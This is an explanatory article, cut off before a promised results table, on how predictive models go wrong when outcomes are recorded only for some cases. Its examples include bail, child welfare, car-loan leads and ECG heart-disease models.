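# Choosing what an AI system should predict when some outcomes are only partly observed

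## Outcomes, targets and the ways an outcome goes unrecorded

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a case from known information. A hospital's model may use a recording of a patient's heartbeat to score the risk of a heart attack. A lender's model may use an application form to estimate the chance of default. To build such a model, programmers gather past cases in which both the information and the answer are recorded. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores are close to the answers, so the programmers do not write the scoring rules themselves. The hospital or lender then applies the model to new cases, whose answers nobody knows yet.

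The *outcome of interest* is what the designer wants to know or improve, such as whether a patient is ill, whether a post harms its readers, or whether a chatbot's reply is correct. The *target*, or label, is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. When a company trains a language model by rewarding its better replies, the reward serves as the target. The target is sometimes the outcome itself, but often it cannot be, because the outcome is recorded for only some cases, or for none, while a narrower quantity is recorded for nearly all. The target may then differ from the outcome of interest even if it is measured perfectly, and this difference is called the *target gap*.

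Designers commonly judge a model's scores by the AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the target event happened than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Two patients with heart attacks and three without make six such pairs, and a model that orders five of the six correctly has an AUC of five sixths, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and below 0.5 people at lower risk tend to get the higher scores. An AUC applies only to the target and group of people it was measured on, so a high AUC for recorded diagnoses among tested patients does not show how well the model ranks untested patients.

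### Four ways an outcome escapes the record

The most familiar gap arises when outcomes are recorded only for the cases someone chose to test, release, review or report. Such outcomes are known as *selective labels*. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose prediction targets. One had been building a model to flag patients at a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. An early version predicted test results well, but the data scientist then noticed that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, whereas the clinic would run the model on every patient. The team found no workaround and dropped the project.

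An outcome may also be recorded for everyone, but inaccurately. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses height as an example. Each recorded height is the true height plus an error, and if a ruler's errors are random, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, so collecting more of these reports does not average the error away. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that even labels that are more than 90% accurate can bias the analysis built on them. This is easy to see when an outcome is rare. Suppose that 2% of posts are harmful and that reviewers judge 95% of harmful posts and 95% of harmless ones correctly. Of every 1,000 posts, they will mark 19 harmful ones and 49 harmless ones as harmful, so nearly three quarters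 of the "harmful" labels are false.

Some outcomes are eventually recorded, but only after years. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial at Georgia State University of an advising programme that used student data to guide advisers. The programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, and the trial took six years. A designer who chooses graduation as the target has to train on students who enrolled years ago, while first-year grades arrive within months. Ten-year risk of heart disease, which came up in the interviews with data scientists, has the same drawback, with a longer wait.

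In the remaining case, better record-keeping would not help. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes how, in 1995, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. Its AUC was 0.86, and there was no reason to think that anyone had miscounted the deaths. But another program, trained on the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors said this was likely because they tended to treat asthmatics more aggressively, often in intensive care, and the treatment worked. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all patients received the same care. No hospital can record that hypothetical outcome, because each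 patient goes through only one course of treatment.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, write the distinction as two averages. E[*Y* | *X*] is the average recorded outcome among people with characteristics *X*, given the decisions officials made. E[*Y*(0) | *X*] is the average outcome for the same people if nobody had intervened. A child-welfare hotline that must decide which calls to investigate needs the second average, but the agency can never observe *Y*(0) for the children it investigated.

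Even strong AI systems easily make this mistake. Zhang and Coston asked five OpenAI and Anthropic models, all available in September 2026, to write prediction code for three such settings. When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, the models wrote code to predict the outcome without intervention in 2% of healthcare answers, 23% of child-welfare answers and 78% of employment answers. In 57% of the child-welfare answers, the accompanying text described the problem but the code didn't solve it. When the prompt plainly described how the intervention affects outcomes and what the predictions are for, the share of answers predicting the outcome without intervention rose to at least 99% in all three settings. The models could evidently do the right analysis once the question was stated, so somebody on the project has to state it.

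### A part of the outcome, or a stand-in for it

A designer who gives up on predicting the full outcome can narrow the target in two different ways, and much of the literature uses the word "proxy" for both.

One option is to keep only part of the outcome. Acute coronary syndrome covers several conditions in which the blood supply to the heart muscle suddenly falls. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) compared models trained on the whole syndrome with models trained on single conditions within it. One of these was STEMI, a type of heart attack that doctors define by a characteristic pattern on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Every STEMI is a case of the syndrome, so a patient who truly has a STEMI never counts as a false alarm for the syndrome. The target gap therefore consists entirely of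 the cases left out, such as unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but blood tests show no dead muscle.

The other is to predict a *stand-in*, a different quantity that tends to move with the outcome, as when a health system predicts medical spending in place of illness. Here the target gap can go in either direction, because a stand-in can understate or overstate the outcome. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts consult, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition misses people who reoffend without being caught and counts people who are arrested without having committed an offence. A stand-in can also be wrong even when it correlates strongly with the outcome, just as a scale that always reads five kilograms light correlates perfectly with weight. *proxymate* (2026), which describes a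 method for checking stand-in outcomes in use at Meta, notes that experimental estimates based on a closely correlated stand-in can still be systematically off. Where several reasonable stand-ins exist, a model's evaluation may depend heavily on which one the evaluator picked, a weakness that *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) sets out to address.

### Recorded for everyone, or detectable in the input

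A target is *fully recorded* if its value is known for every case on which the system will be used. Its *recoverability* is whether the model can work out that value from the information it receives. These are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse because both make a target convenient.

In the heart data, whether a condition is recorded is separate from whether the ECG reveals it. Schubert and colleagues used data from a hospital in Chongqing where all 18,909 patients had undergone angiography, a catheter-based X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, so the records showed whether each patient had each condition. Models given only the ECG reached an AUC of 0.908 for STEMI but just 0.618 for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG looking normal. Conversely, an emergency patient who never had an angiogram may have an ECG that plainly shows a blocked artery but no confirmed diagnosis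 on file.

A narrower target can be easier to detect without being recorded for more patients. STEMI is much easier to detect than acute coronary syndrome as a whole, but neither is confirmed in untested patients. Spending, by contrast, is recorded for every insured patient, regardless of how well a given input predicts it.

### From dealers' decisions to credit scores

A project in car finance shows that a team can switch to a narrower target and gain neither advantage. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company in 2017. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor or short credit histories who wanted a car loan. It sold these "leads" to dealers, and handled close to two million of them that year. Its managers wanted to improve the leads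 so that dealers would keep buying.

Staff had to define the quality of a lead. Some thought of the applicant's salary, others of whether the dealer stocked the right car. They eventually agreed that a good lead was one that the particular dealer would finance, which made dealers' decisions the natural target. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and they had little reason to. The data scientists said the records were too sparse and advised the company to start collecting better ones. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

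The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. CarCorp could not get exact scores from the credit bureaus without each applicant's explicit consent. Partner firms supplied score ranges for about 10% of leads, but the ranges differed between firms, so one might report 476–525 where another reported 451–500. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval, so the team reduced the task to predicting whether a person's score was above 500. Many leads were in the 476–525 range, which includes scores on both sides of that threshold. At best, the models did slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postal area did not help, and the team decided against buying a commercial dataset it could not try first. Two months later, the company halted the project.

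Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain" of proxies, in which credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, the dealer's decision for the likelihood of finance, and that likelihood for quality. The new target was on file for only a tenth of the cases and could barely be predicted from the rest of the data. It would also have changed who got a chance at a loan. A system that matched people to dealers could have sent an applicant with a score of 480 to a dealer who had financed such people before, whereas the 500 cutoff would have excluded that applicant. But dealers' past decisions were not a neutral standard, and a model trained on them would have reproduced any prejudices the dealers had. Passi and Barocas decline to say which target was fairer, and that seems hard to judge without first deciding what the project was for.

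Data scientists seem to make many such changes of target to improve accuracy. In the interviews by Guerdan and colleagues, several set strict minimums for predictive performance, in one case an AUC of 0.7, but were more flexible about whether the target captured the original concept. One couldn't predict heart complications of diabetes well, so switched to kidney complications, which were closely tied to measurements the model already used as inputs. That project was meant only to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist said that a clinical system would need more care. The interviews covered fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they can't show how common this practice is. Still, data scientists who insist on a minimum accuracy but are flexible about relevance will tend to choose whatever target is easiest to predict.

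### How proxy labels go wrong

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper led by the same researcher, gives a general account of these failures. It separates the outcome of interest, *Y*\*, from the recorded label, *Y*. It also distinguishes cases where the decision that the model informs can change the outcome from cases where it can't. If people use a model to count the jellybeans in a picture, their guess doesn't change the number of beans, but a decision to grant bail, pay for treatment or investigate a family does affect what happens next.

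Where the decision has no such effect, the only source of bias in the framework is *measurement error*, which is any systematic difference between *Y*\* and *Y*, such as when people overstate their height or when arrests are used to measure crime. Where the decision does matter, there are four more sources. *Intervention effects* occur when past decisions changed the outcomes, as treatment did in the data that misled the pneumonia model. *Selective labels* occur when some outcomes are unobserved, such as rearrest among defendants who stayed in jail. *Selection bias* occurs when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so the recorded cases over-represent some groups and under-represent others. *Confounding* occurs when something outside the data influenced both the decision and the outcome, as when a social worker acts on a remark made over the telephone that also bears on the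 child's safety. One dataset can have several of these biases, and confounding in particular limits how well standard statistical corrections can fix the others.

The framework also splits building a model into two steps. In the measurement step, the designer chooses an estimate of *Y*\* based on the recorded data. The simplest choice, often made without stating it, is to use *Y* itself. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict the chosen estimate. The usual test, on cases held back from training, checks only the prediction step. It can't check the measurement step because *Y*\* is not in the data. Designers have to justify that step in other ways, such as by testing whether a model trained on one stand-in for *Y*\* also predicts others that experts consider reasonable.

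Most researchers have skipped that argument. Guerdan and colleagues found that 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help treated the label as the outcome and assumed that decisions did not affect it. These assumptions are harmless in an experiment with jellybeans, but they matter when someone applies the findings to courts or hospitals.

The paper recommends the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed in a study of child-welfare screening. People using the test imagine a model that predicts the target perfectly and consider what would still worry them. At CarCorp, a perfect predictor of the 500 line would still have withheld people whom some dealer was willing to finance. With a perfect STEMI detector, the worry would be patients with other coronary conditions.

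However, the test exposes only the target's faults. It doesn't account for the errors a narrower target may avoid, which come from learning the right outcome from a partial or distorted record. To decide whether the narrower target is better, a designer has to weigh the two kinds of error, usually without being able to measure either directly.

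## Training on outcomes recorded only for some cases

Labels are selective when a decision about a case determines whether anyone learns its outcome. If programmers train a model on the known outcomes, its scores reflect those cases, even if its users apply it to everyone.

The standard example is bail, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses to explain the difficulty. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. If the defendant goes home, the court records whether they return. A defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a hearing, so nobody finds out whether that person would have come back. Liu and colleagues explain that American judges may also require money as a condition of release, so outcomes are missing for defendants who stay in jail because they cannot pay.

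*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) states the resulting error in symbols. *X* is the information the model receives, *Y* is the outcome, and *D* is the human decision, with *D* = 1 if the decision allows the outcome to be observed. The court wants P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of a missed hearing among all defendants with characteristics *X*. Training on the court's records gives P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among only those whom a judge released.

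These two quantities differ when judges act on something outside *X*, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 who seem reliable, and 6 of them miss their hearing, so the model learns a risk of 10% for anyone with that file. If 16 of the 40 in jail would also have missed their hearing, the true risk is 22%. A court that relied on the model and released all 100 would expect 10 missed hearings but see 22. In medicine, the error tends to go the other way, because doctors order tests for people who seem ill, so illness looks more common in the records than it is.

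Medical researchers studied this problem for decades under the name *verification bias*, and Schubert and colleagues cite work on it from 1978 and 1983. At first, researchers were concerned with evaluating diagnostic tests. Suppose a quick test detects 70 of 100 ill patients. Doctors send everyone with a positive result for a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with a negative result. The biopsies confirm the illness in the 70 patients the quick test caught and in 3 it missed, so the test seems to detect 96% of cases when it actually detects 70%.

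Machine learning researchers began studying this problem much later, but have since found it in many fields. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, student placement, policing, lending, financial auditing, wildlife conservation and social media moderation. Banks, for example, find out about repayment only for the people they lend to, and employers can observe job performance only for those they hire.

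### How the record can reverse a ranking

Selective labels can make a model rank people in the wrong order, as well as make its scores too high or too low. Suppose a clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients. Group A's files suggest a low risk, but 100 of its patients have a symptom that isn't in the model's data, perhaps a pain they describe to the doctor. Half of those 100 are ill, compared with 2% of the other 900. Doctors test only the 100 with the symptom. In group B, 20% of patients are ill, and doctors test them all.

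| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients tested | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ill patients among the tested | 50 | 200 |
| Ill patients among the untested | 18 | 0 |
| Illness rate in the record | 50% | 20% |
| True illness rate | 6.8% | 20% |

A model trained on the recorded results gives group A a risk of 50% and group B a risk of 20%, although group B's true risk is about three times group A's. Suppose the clinic then sees 2,000 similar patients and can test only half. If it follows the model, it will test group A and find 68 ill patients, but testing group B would find 200.

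An audit of the records in this example would find no mistakes. Every test result is correct, and the doctors chose well, since 1,100 tests found 250 of the 268 ill patients. Their skill causes the problem, because the 100 patients they tested from group A are so unlike the 900 they didn't test. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because with ten times as many patients the record would still show 50% and 20%, only more precisely.

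The same arithmetic can make a model reverse, rather than copy, the prejudice of the people whose decisions determine its training data. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove that this happens under certain assumptions. Suppose police officers search Black pedestrians for contraband on weaker suspicion than white pedestrians. The Black pedestrians they search then include many who gave little cause, so these searches turn up contraband less often than they would under a stricter standard. A model trained on the results therefore gives Black pedestrians lower risk scores. In hiring, a manager who demands more of Black applicants hires only the strongest of them, so a model trained on employees' performance favours Black applicants.

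Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal", and it depends on what the model predicts. It disappears if the model predicts the officer's decision to search, or if the programmer keeps everyone in the data and counts people who weren't searched as carrying nothing. Models trained either way inherit the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013. They took stops that had led to a search and withheld the officer's stated reason for the stop from the model. They then deleted the results of half the searches, choosing which to delete so as to simulate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on the remaining search results put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the other two models put more there.

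Counting unrecorded cases as negative gives every case an outcome, but the resulting rates are roughly right only if most of the positive cases were recorded. In the clinic, the doctors found most of the ill patients, so this method would put Group A's rate at 5%, close to the true 6.8%, and would rank the groups correctly. If the doctors had dismissed the complaints of some group and rarely tested its members, that group would have looked healthy.

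The proof also assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. If officers plant evidence on some people or overlook it on others, the search results will reflect their prejudice. A model that favours a group is also not necessarily more accurate about it. In the hiring example, the more prejudiced the manager is, the more the model overestimates the applicants who faced the higher bar.

### Why testing the model does not reveal the problem

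The usual test on held-back cases also leaves out cases with no recorded outcome, because the held-back cases come from the same partial record as the training data. In the clinic example, a model that ranks group A above group B has an AUC of 0.57 on the tested patients, slightly better than guessing. On all 2,000 patients, its AUC is 0.36, worse than guessing. Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal in real heart data.

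Bail adds a difficulty because the court wants to know whether the model would do better than its judges. The court can look up what a person did after a judge released them, even if the model would have detained them, but it has no such record for a person whom the judge detained and the model would have released. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore proposed a comparison that uses differences between judges. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the evaluation data come from the same decision system the designer wants to improve.

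This problem is especially troubling in intensive care. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of whether patients will recover after a cardiac arrest. When doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. If a model also predicts no recovery for these patients, the recorded outcomes can't show that it is wrong. The paper concludes that observed outcomes are not enough to evaluate such a model, and it uses experts' judgments of what would have happened in the uncertain cases.

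An evaluation can misstate a model's performance when the recorded cases are unusually easy or hard to classify, even if the model's risk estimates are exact and nobody used hidden information to choose those cases. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that gave each patient's exact risk. Its *sensitivity*, the share of positive cases that it flags, was 0.75. The same model's measured sensitivity was 0.63 when the simulation mostly recorded hard cases and 0.85 when it mostly recorded easy ones.

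Which performance measures are distorted depends on which cases are missing from the record. In another of their simulations, negative cases were half as likely as positive ones to be recorded. Sensitivity stayed at 0.75 because it depends only on positive cases. But the model's risk scores looked too low, because positive cases made up a larger share of the record than of the population.

Partial records can also make a good model look bad. Corbin and colleagues trained models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of three common laboratory tests. They then simulated alerting doctors to skip a test when the model predicts its result with near certainty. If doctors follow these alerts, the hospital records only the results that the model predicts with less certainty. The AUC on those cases was up to 20% below the true AUC. A hospital that saw such a drop might withdraw a tool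 that was working as intended.

### Two conditions for leaving unrecorded cases out

Programmers can safely ignore unrecorded cases, or make up for them by giving more weight to similar recorded ones, if two conditions hold.

- *Overlap*, also called positivity: every kind of case has some chance of entering the record. In symbols, P(*D* = 1 | *X*) is above zero for every *X*.
- *Ignorability*: nothing outside *X* influences both the outcome and whether the case enters the record. In symbols, *Y* is independent of *D* given *X*.

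These conditions are enough because, under ignorability, tested and untested patients who look the same to the model are equally likely to be ill. The illness rate among the tested therefore equals the rate among all such patients, so P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) = P(*Y* | *X*). Overlap ensures that some of these patients were tested, so the model can learn that rate. If the clinic had tested 100 randomly chosen patients from group A, about 7 would have been ill, and the recorded rate would have been close to the true one.

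A sufficiently flexible model can then learn the correct risks from the recorded cases alone. Overall figures such as sensitivity still need reweighting if some kinds of patient are more likely to be recorded than others. This was the case in the simulation with easy and hard cases, where weighting brought the measured sensitivity back to 0.75.

The clinic example can break either condition, depending on the model's inputs. Suppose the only input is that a patient is in group A. Doctors tested 10% of that group, so there is overlap, but ignorability fails because patients with the symptom are more likely both to be tested and to be ill. Reweighting does not help, because counting each tested patient as ten turns 50 ill patients out of 100 into 500 out of 1,000, and the rate is still 50%.

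Now suppose that the clinic adds the symptom to the patients' files. Nothing relevant is hidden from the model any more, so ignorability holds. But the model now separates out the 900 people in group A without the symptom, and doctors tested none of them. Overlap fails for this group, and there are no recorded cases to reweight. The model can only estimate their risk from other patients, whose rates are 50% and 20%, while the true rate for these 900 people is 2%.

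This trade-off is general. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that researchers often add variables to make ignorability plausible, but each one makes overlap harder to satisfy. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the more someone knows about a case, the easier it is to predict the decision, and that if the decision is perfectly predictable, some kinds of case have no chance of receiving a given decision.

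Many statistical methods need *strict* overlap, meaning that every case's chance of being recorded is above some fixed minimum, such as 1%. D'Amour and colleagues show that when there are many variables, this requires the recorded and unrecorded cases to be nearly alike on average across them. That is unlikely when someone has been choosing which cases get recorded. Without ignorability and strict overlap, a programmer may have to accept an inexact answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the trade-off between a model's fairness and its accuracy, gives exact results only under both conditions. Where decision-makers use information the model lacks, the paper gives partial results, and only for some error measures.

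### Why overlap usually fails

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, even when no relevant information is hidden, because the people who decide which outcomes get recorded base their decisions on predictions of those same outcomes. When a case is easy, they all make the same decision. If that decision prevents the outcome from being observed, no case of that kind enters the record. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants would still score such a person, but only by extrapolating from people accused of other crimes.

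The researchers examined this in records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which takes more than 15,000 calls a year. Their data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, with over 800 variables for each report. The data showed whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years only for the reports that staff chose to investigate. The researchers trained one model to predict the staff's decisions, which were recorded for every report, and another to predict removals, using only the investigated reports. When the first model predicted that staff would almost certainly not investigate a report but the second predicted a high risk of removal, either the staff or the second model had to be wrong.

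The two models mostly agreed. The removal model gave fairly low scores to reports that staff would confidently have set aside, and there were few such reports. The lack of overlap therefore seems to have mattered little here, though the removal model's agreement with staff does not prove that either was right.

The researchers then altered the data to imitate a more consistent staff. They kept the real decisions and outcomes only for reports with more than a 90% predicted chance of investigation, and marked all the others as uninvestigated and ending without a removal. The removal model trained on this data did badly on the uninvestigated reports, a failure that testing on the investigated reports alone did not reveal. The altered data assumes that the staff are right. Real experts may agree because they share a misconception, a possibility that the researchers left for later work.

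Replacing the experts with a model can remove the hidden information but also eliminate overlap. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a lender, college or court that accepts everyone whose score reaches a cutoff and observes outcomes only for those it accepts. The decision depends only on the model's inputs, so ignorability holds, but applicants below the cutoff have no chance of having their outcomes recorded. If the lender retrains its model on the loans it made, the data will include no one the old model wrongly refused.

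## Predicting the part of a disease that the model can see

How much damage selective labels do depends partly on the target. Schubert and colleagues argue that a disease is especially risky to predict from partial records when some cases leave little or no trace in the model's input. In complete records, these cases mostly just make the predictions less accurate. But when doctors choose whom to test, a model can appear to predict these cases among tested patients while ranking untested patients in the wrong order. The researchers derived this effect mathematically, reproduced it in a simulation, and looked for it in the records of heart patients in China and the United States.

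### The heart conditions and their tests

Besides STEMI and unstable angina, acute coronary syndrome includes a third condition, NSTEMI, or "non-ST-elevation" heart attack. The name refers to the ST segment, a part of the ECG trace that is typically raised in a STEMI but not in an NSTEMI. Doctors tell an NSTEMI from unstable angina with a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

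Another diagnosis, occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), depends on the state of the arteries. It means a sudden blockage has stopped all or nearly all flow through one of them. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* (Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that only some of these blockages raise the ST segment. A patient with an OMI may therefore have either a STEMI or an NSTEMI.

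If an angiogram shows a serious narrowing, doctors may hold the artery open with a stent, or a surgeon may route blood around the narrowing with a bypass graft. Both are forms of *revascularisation*. Angiography is invasive because doctors thread a catheter into the arteries, so they reserve it for patients they have good reason to think have heart disease. They judge this from the ECG and from the patient's symptoms, history and troponin level. A model that reads only ECGs doesn't receive the other information.

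That extra information matters because an ECG can look normal during unstable angina or an NSTEMI. *Clinical characteristics and diagnostic challenges of non-ST-segment elevation acute coronary syndrome* (Zhang and Shen, 2026) gives several reasons. The affected area may be small, or at the back of the heart, where the standard electrodes pick up little. The shortage of blood may have passed before anyone recorded the ECG, or other vessels may have kept the muscle partly supplied.

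### Why hidden disease looks predictable among tested patients

Schubert and colleagues split the outcome *Y* into visible disease, which shows in the input *X* (here, an ECG), and hidden disease, which does not. They call these the recoverable part, *Y*<sub>R</sub>, and the unrecoverable part, *Y*<sub>U</sub>. A patient has the disease if either part is present. The chance of visible disease, *p*<sub>R</sub>(*x*), depends on the ECG, while the chance of hidden disease, π<sub>U</sub>, is the same for every ECG.

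If doctors tested everyone, hidden disease would add about the same amount to every patient's risk and would not change the ranking. But suppose that hidden disease causes symptoms that lead doctors to order tests. Among patients whose ECG looks like *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the share of those with hidden disease whom doctors test, and *b*(*x*) the share of those without it. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes a probability, gives the odds of hidden disease among the tested (*D* = 1):

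P(*Y*<sub>U</sub> = 1 | *x*, *D* = 1) / P(*Y*<sub>U</sub> = 0 | *x*, *D* = 1) = [π<sub>U</sub> / (1 − π<sub>U</sub>)] × [*a*(*x*) / *b*(*x*)]

The first bracket is the odds of hidden disease before anyone is tested, which are the same for every ECG, but the second bracket varies. When an ECG looks alarming, doctors test nearly everyone, so *a* and *b* are both high and their ratio is close to one. When an ECG looks normal, doctors test few patients unless something else worries them, so *b* is small and the ratio can be large. Among the untested, the second bracket becomes (1 − *a*(*x*)) / (1 − *b*(*x*)), which is below one whenever *a* is larger than *b*. Hidden disease is therefore unusually common among tested patients with normal ECGs and unusually rare among untested ones.

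An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 5% of patients have hidden disease, whether their ECGs are normal or abnormal, and doctors test 90% of the patients who have it. Among patients without hidden disease, doctors test 90% of those with abnormal ECGs but only 10% of those with normal ECGs.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With hidden disease | 50 | 50 |
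| With visible disease | 20 | 200 |
| True disease rate | 7% | 25% |
| Disease rate among the tested | 34% (47 of 140) | 25% (225 of 900) |
| Disease rate among the untested | 3% (23 of 860) | 25% (25 of 100) |

For patients with a normal ECG, the odds of hidden disease start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The ratio *a*/*b* is nine, so the odds among those tested are 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. A model trained on the tested patients therefore learns to predict a higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one, just as the low-risk group ranked as the highest risk in the earlier clinic example. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. An abnormal ECG and worrying symptoms are separate reasons for a test, so a tested patient who lacks one probably has the other.

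The paper also gives a condition for the ranking to reverse. Take a safer-looking ECG *x*<sub>L</sub> and a more alarming one *x*<sub>H</sub>. Assume that no patient has both kinds of disease and that visible disease is about equally common among tested and untested patients with the same ECG. A model trained on the tested patients then puts the safer ECG higher whenever

P(*Y*<sub>U</sub> = 1 | *x*<sub>L</sub>, *D* = 1) − P(*Y*<sub>U</sub> = 1 | *x*<sub>H</sub>, *D* = 1) > *p*<sub>R</sub>(*x*<sub>H</sub>) − *p*<sub>R</sub>(*x*<sub>L</sub>).

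The left side is the false signal that testing creates, and the right side is the true signal in the ECG. In the example, the false signal is 32% minus 5%, or 27 percentage points, and the true signal is 20% minus 2%, or 18 points, so the model ranks the two ECGs in the wrong order. If only 1% of patients had hidden disease, the false signal would fall to about 7 points and the model would rank them correctly. A target with few hidden cases is therefore still usable unless testing is extremely selective.

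### A simulation with known answers

In real data nobody knows who has hidden disease, so Schubert and colleagues first tested the argument on simulated patients. The model received one number for each patient, *X*, between 0 and 1. Among patients without hidden disease, the chance of visible disease rose from 5% at the lowest *X* to 35% at the highest. Hidden disease was unrelated to *X*, but 90% of patients who had it had a warning sign that was not given to the model, compared with 10% of other patients.

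The simulated doctors tested 90% of patients with the warning sign. For patients without it, the chance of a test rose with *X*, from 5% to 90%. The researchers could make testing gradually more selective by blending this policy with one that tested half of all patients at random. They calculated the exact risk among tested patients for each value of *X*, so none of the errors came from a shortage of data or a badly trained model.

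In one set of runs, hidden disease made up 70% of all positive cases. Under random testing, the score for the whole disease ranked untested patients about as well as the score for visible disease. The whole-disease score improved slightly as testing became more targeted, because doctors were removing hidden cases from the untested group. It then deteriorated rapidly, falling below chance when the policy was about 60% targeted and reaching an AUC of 0.38 when it was fully targeted. The score for visible disease remained informative throughout, even though both scores were judged on how well they ranked patients by the whole disease.

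The simulation's settings imply that, under fully targeted testing, about 75% of tested patients with the lowest *X* were ill, compared with 56% of those with the highest. Among untested patients, the rates were about 14% and 56%, respectively.

In the other runs, testing was always fully targeted and the share of hidden disease varied. The score for the whole disease fell below chance once hidden cases made up about 35% to 40% of positive cases, which with these settings was about a tenth of all patients. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease reversed the ranking on its own.

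The researchers then checked whether giving some tested patients more weight in training would solve the problem. They generated 30,000 patients for training and 30,000 for evaluation, trained models on the tested patients, and repeated this ten times. The table shows average results for untested patients under fully targeted testing, with hidden disease again making up 70% of positive cases. The squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

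| Training method | AUC | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole disease, no weights | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Whole disease, weights based on *X* alone | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Whole disease, weights based on the true chance of a test | 0.638 | 0.183 |
| Visible disease only, no weights | 0.638 | 0.214 |

As in the clinic example, weights based on *X* alone left the misleading illness rate at each value of *X* unchanged. The true testing probabilities also depend on the warning sign, so weights based on them are smaller for patients whom doctors tested because of that sign. The model still used only *X* to make predictions. To compute these weights outside a simulation, the hospital would need a record of everything that led its doctors to order a test.

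Predicting only visible disease gave an equally good ranking without that knowledge. Its risk estimates were less accurate because they left out hidden disease. This may not matter to a hospital deciding whom to examine first, but it would matter to one that tells patients their risk or sends home everyone below a fixed threshold. Predicting only visible disease also requires labels that separate it from hidden disease, which a hospital has only if someone recorded the exact diagnosis.

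### Results from two groups of patients

The real data came from two datasets. Every patient in the Chongqing dataset had had an angiogram. The second dataset, published by Nightingale Open Science, covers emergency patients at a large American hospital, most of whom never had their arteries examined. Doctors catheterised the patient within ten days of 2,437 visits. After another 65,854 visits, they ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test, which examines the heart under exertion.

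Schubert and colleagues took three existing ECG models, ST-MEM, ECGFounder and ECGFlow, and trained them further on the catheterised American patients. The models learned to predict revascularisation within ten days, as a stand-in for acute coronary syndrome. About a third of these patients' visits led to revascularisation. Among catheterised patients, the three models reached AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770.

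Nobody had looked at the arteries of untested patients, so the researchers could not check the same target in them and instead used major adverse cardiac events in the next 30 days. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines such an event in these data as troponin-confirmed heart damage after a delayed diagnosis, a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance, or death from any cause. A missed case of acute coronary syndrome can lead to any of these. On this measure, all three models did worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478.

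For the second experiment, the researchers trained each model on the same Chongqing patients but with a different target, then applied it to the American patients without further training. The table shows the results for most of these targets, with the revascularisation models for comparison.

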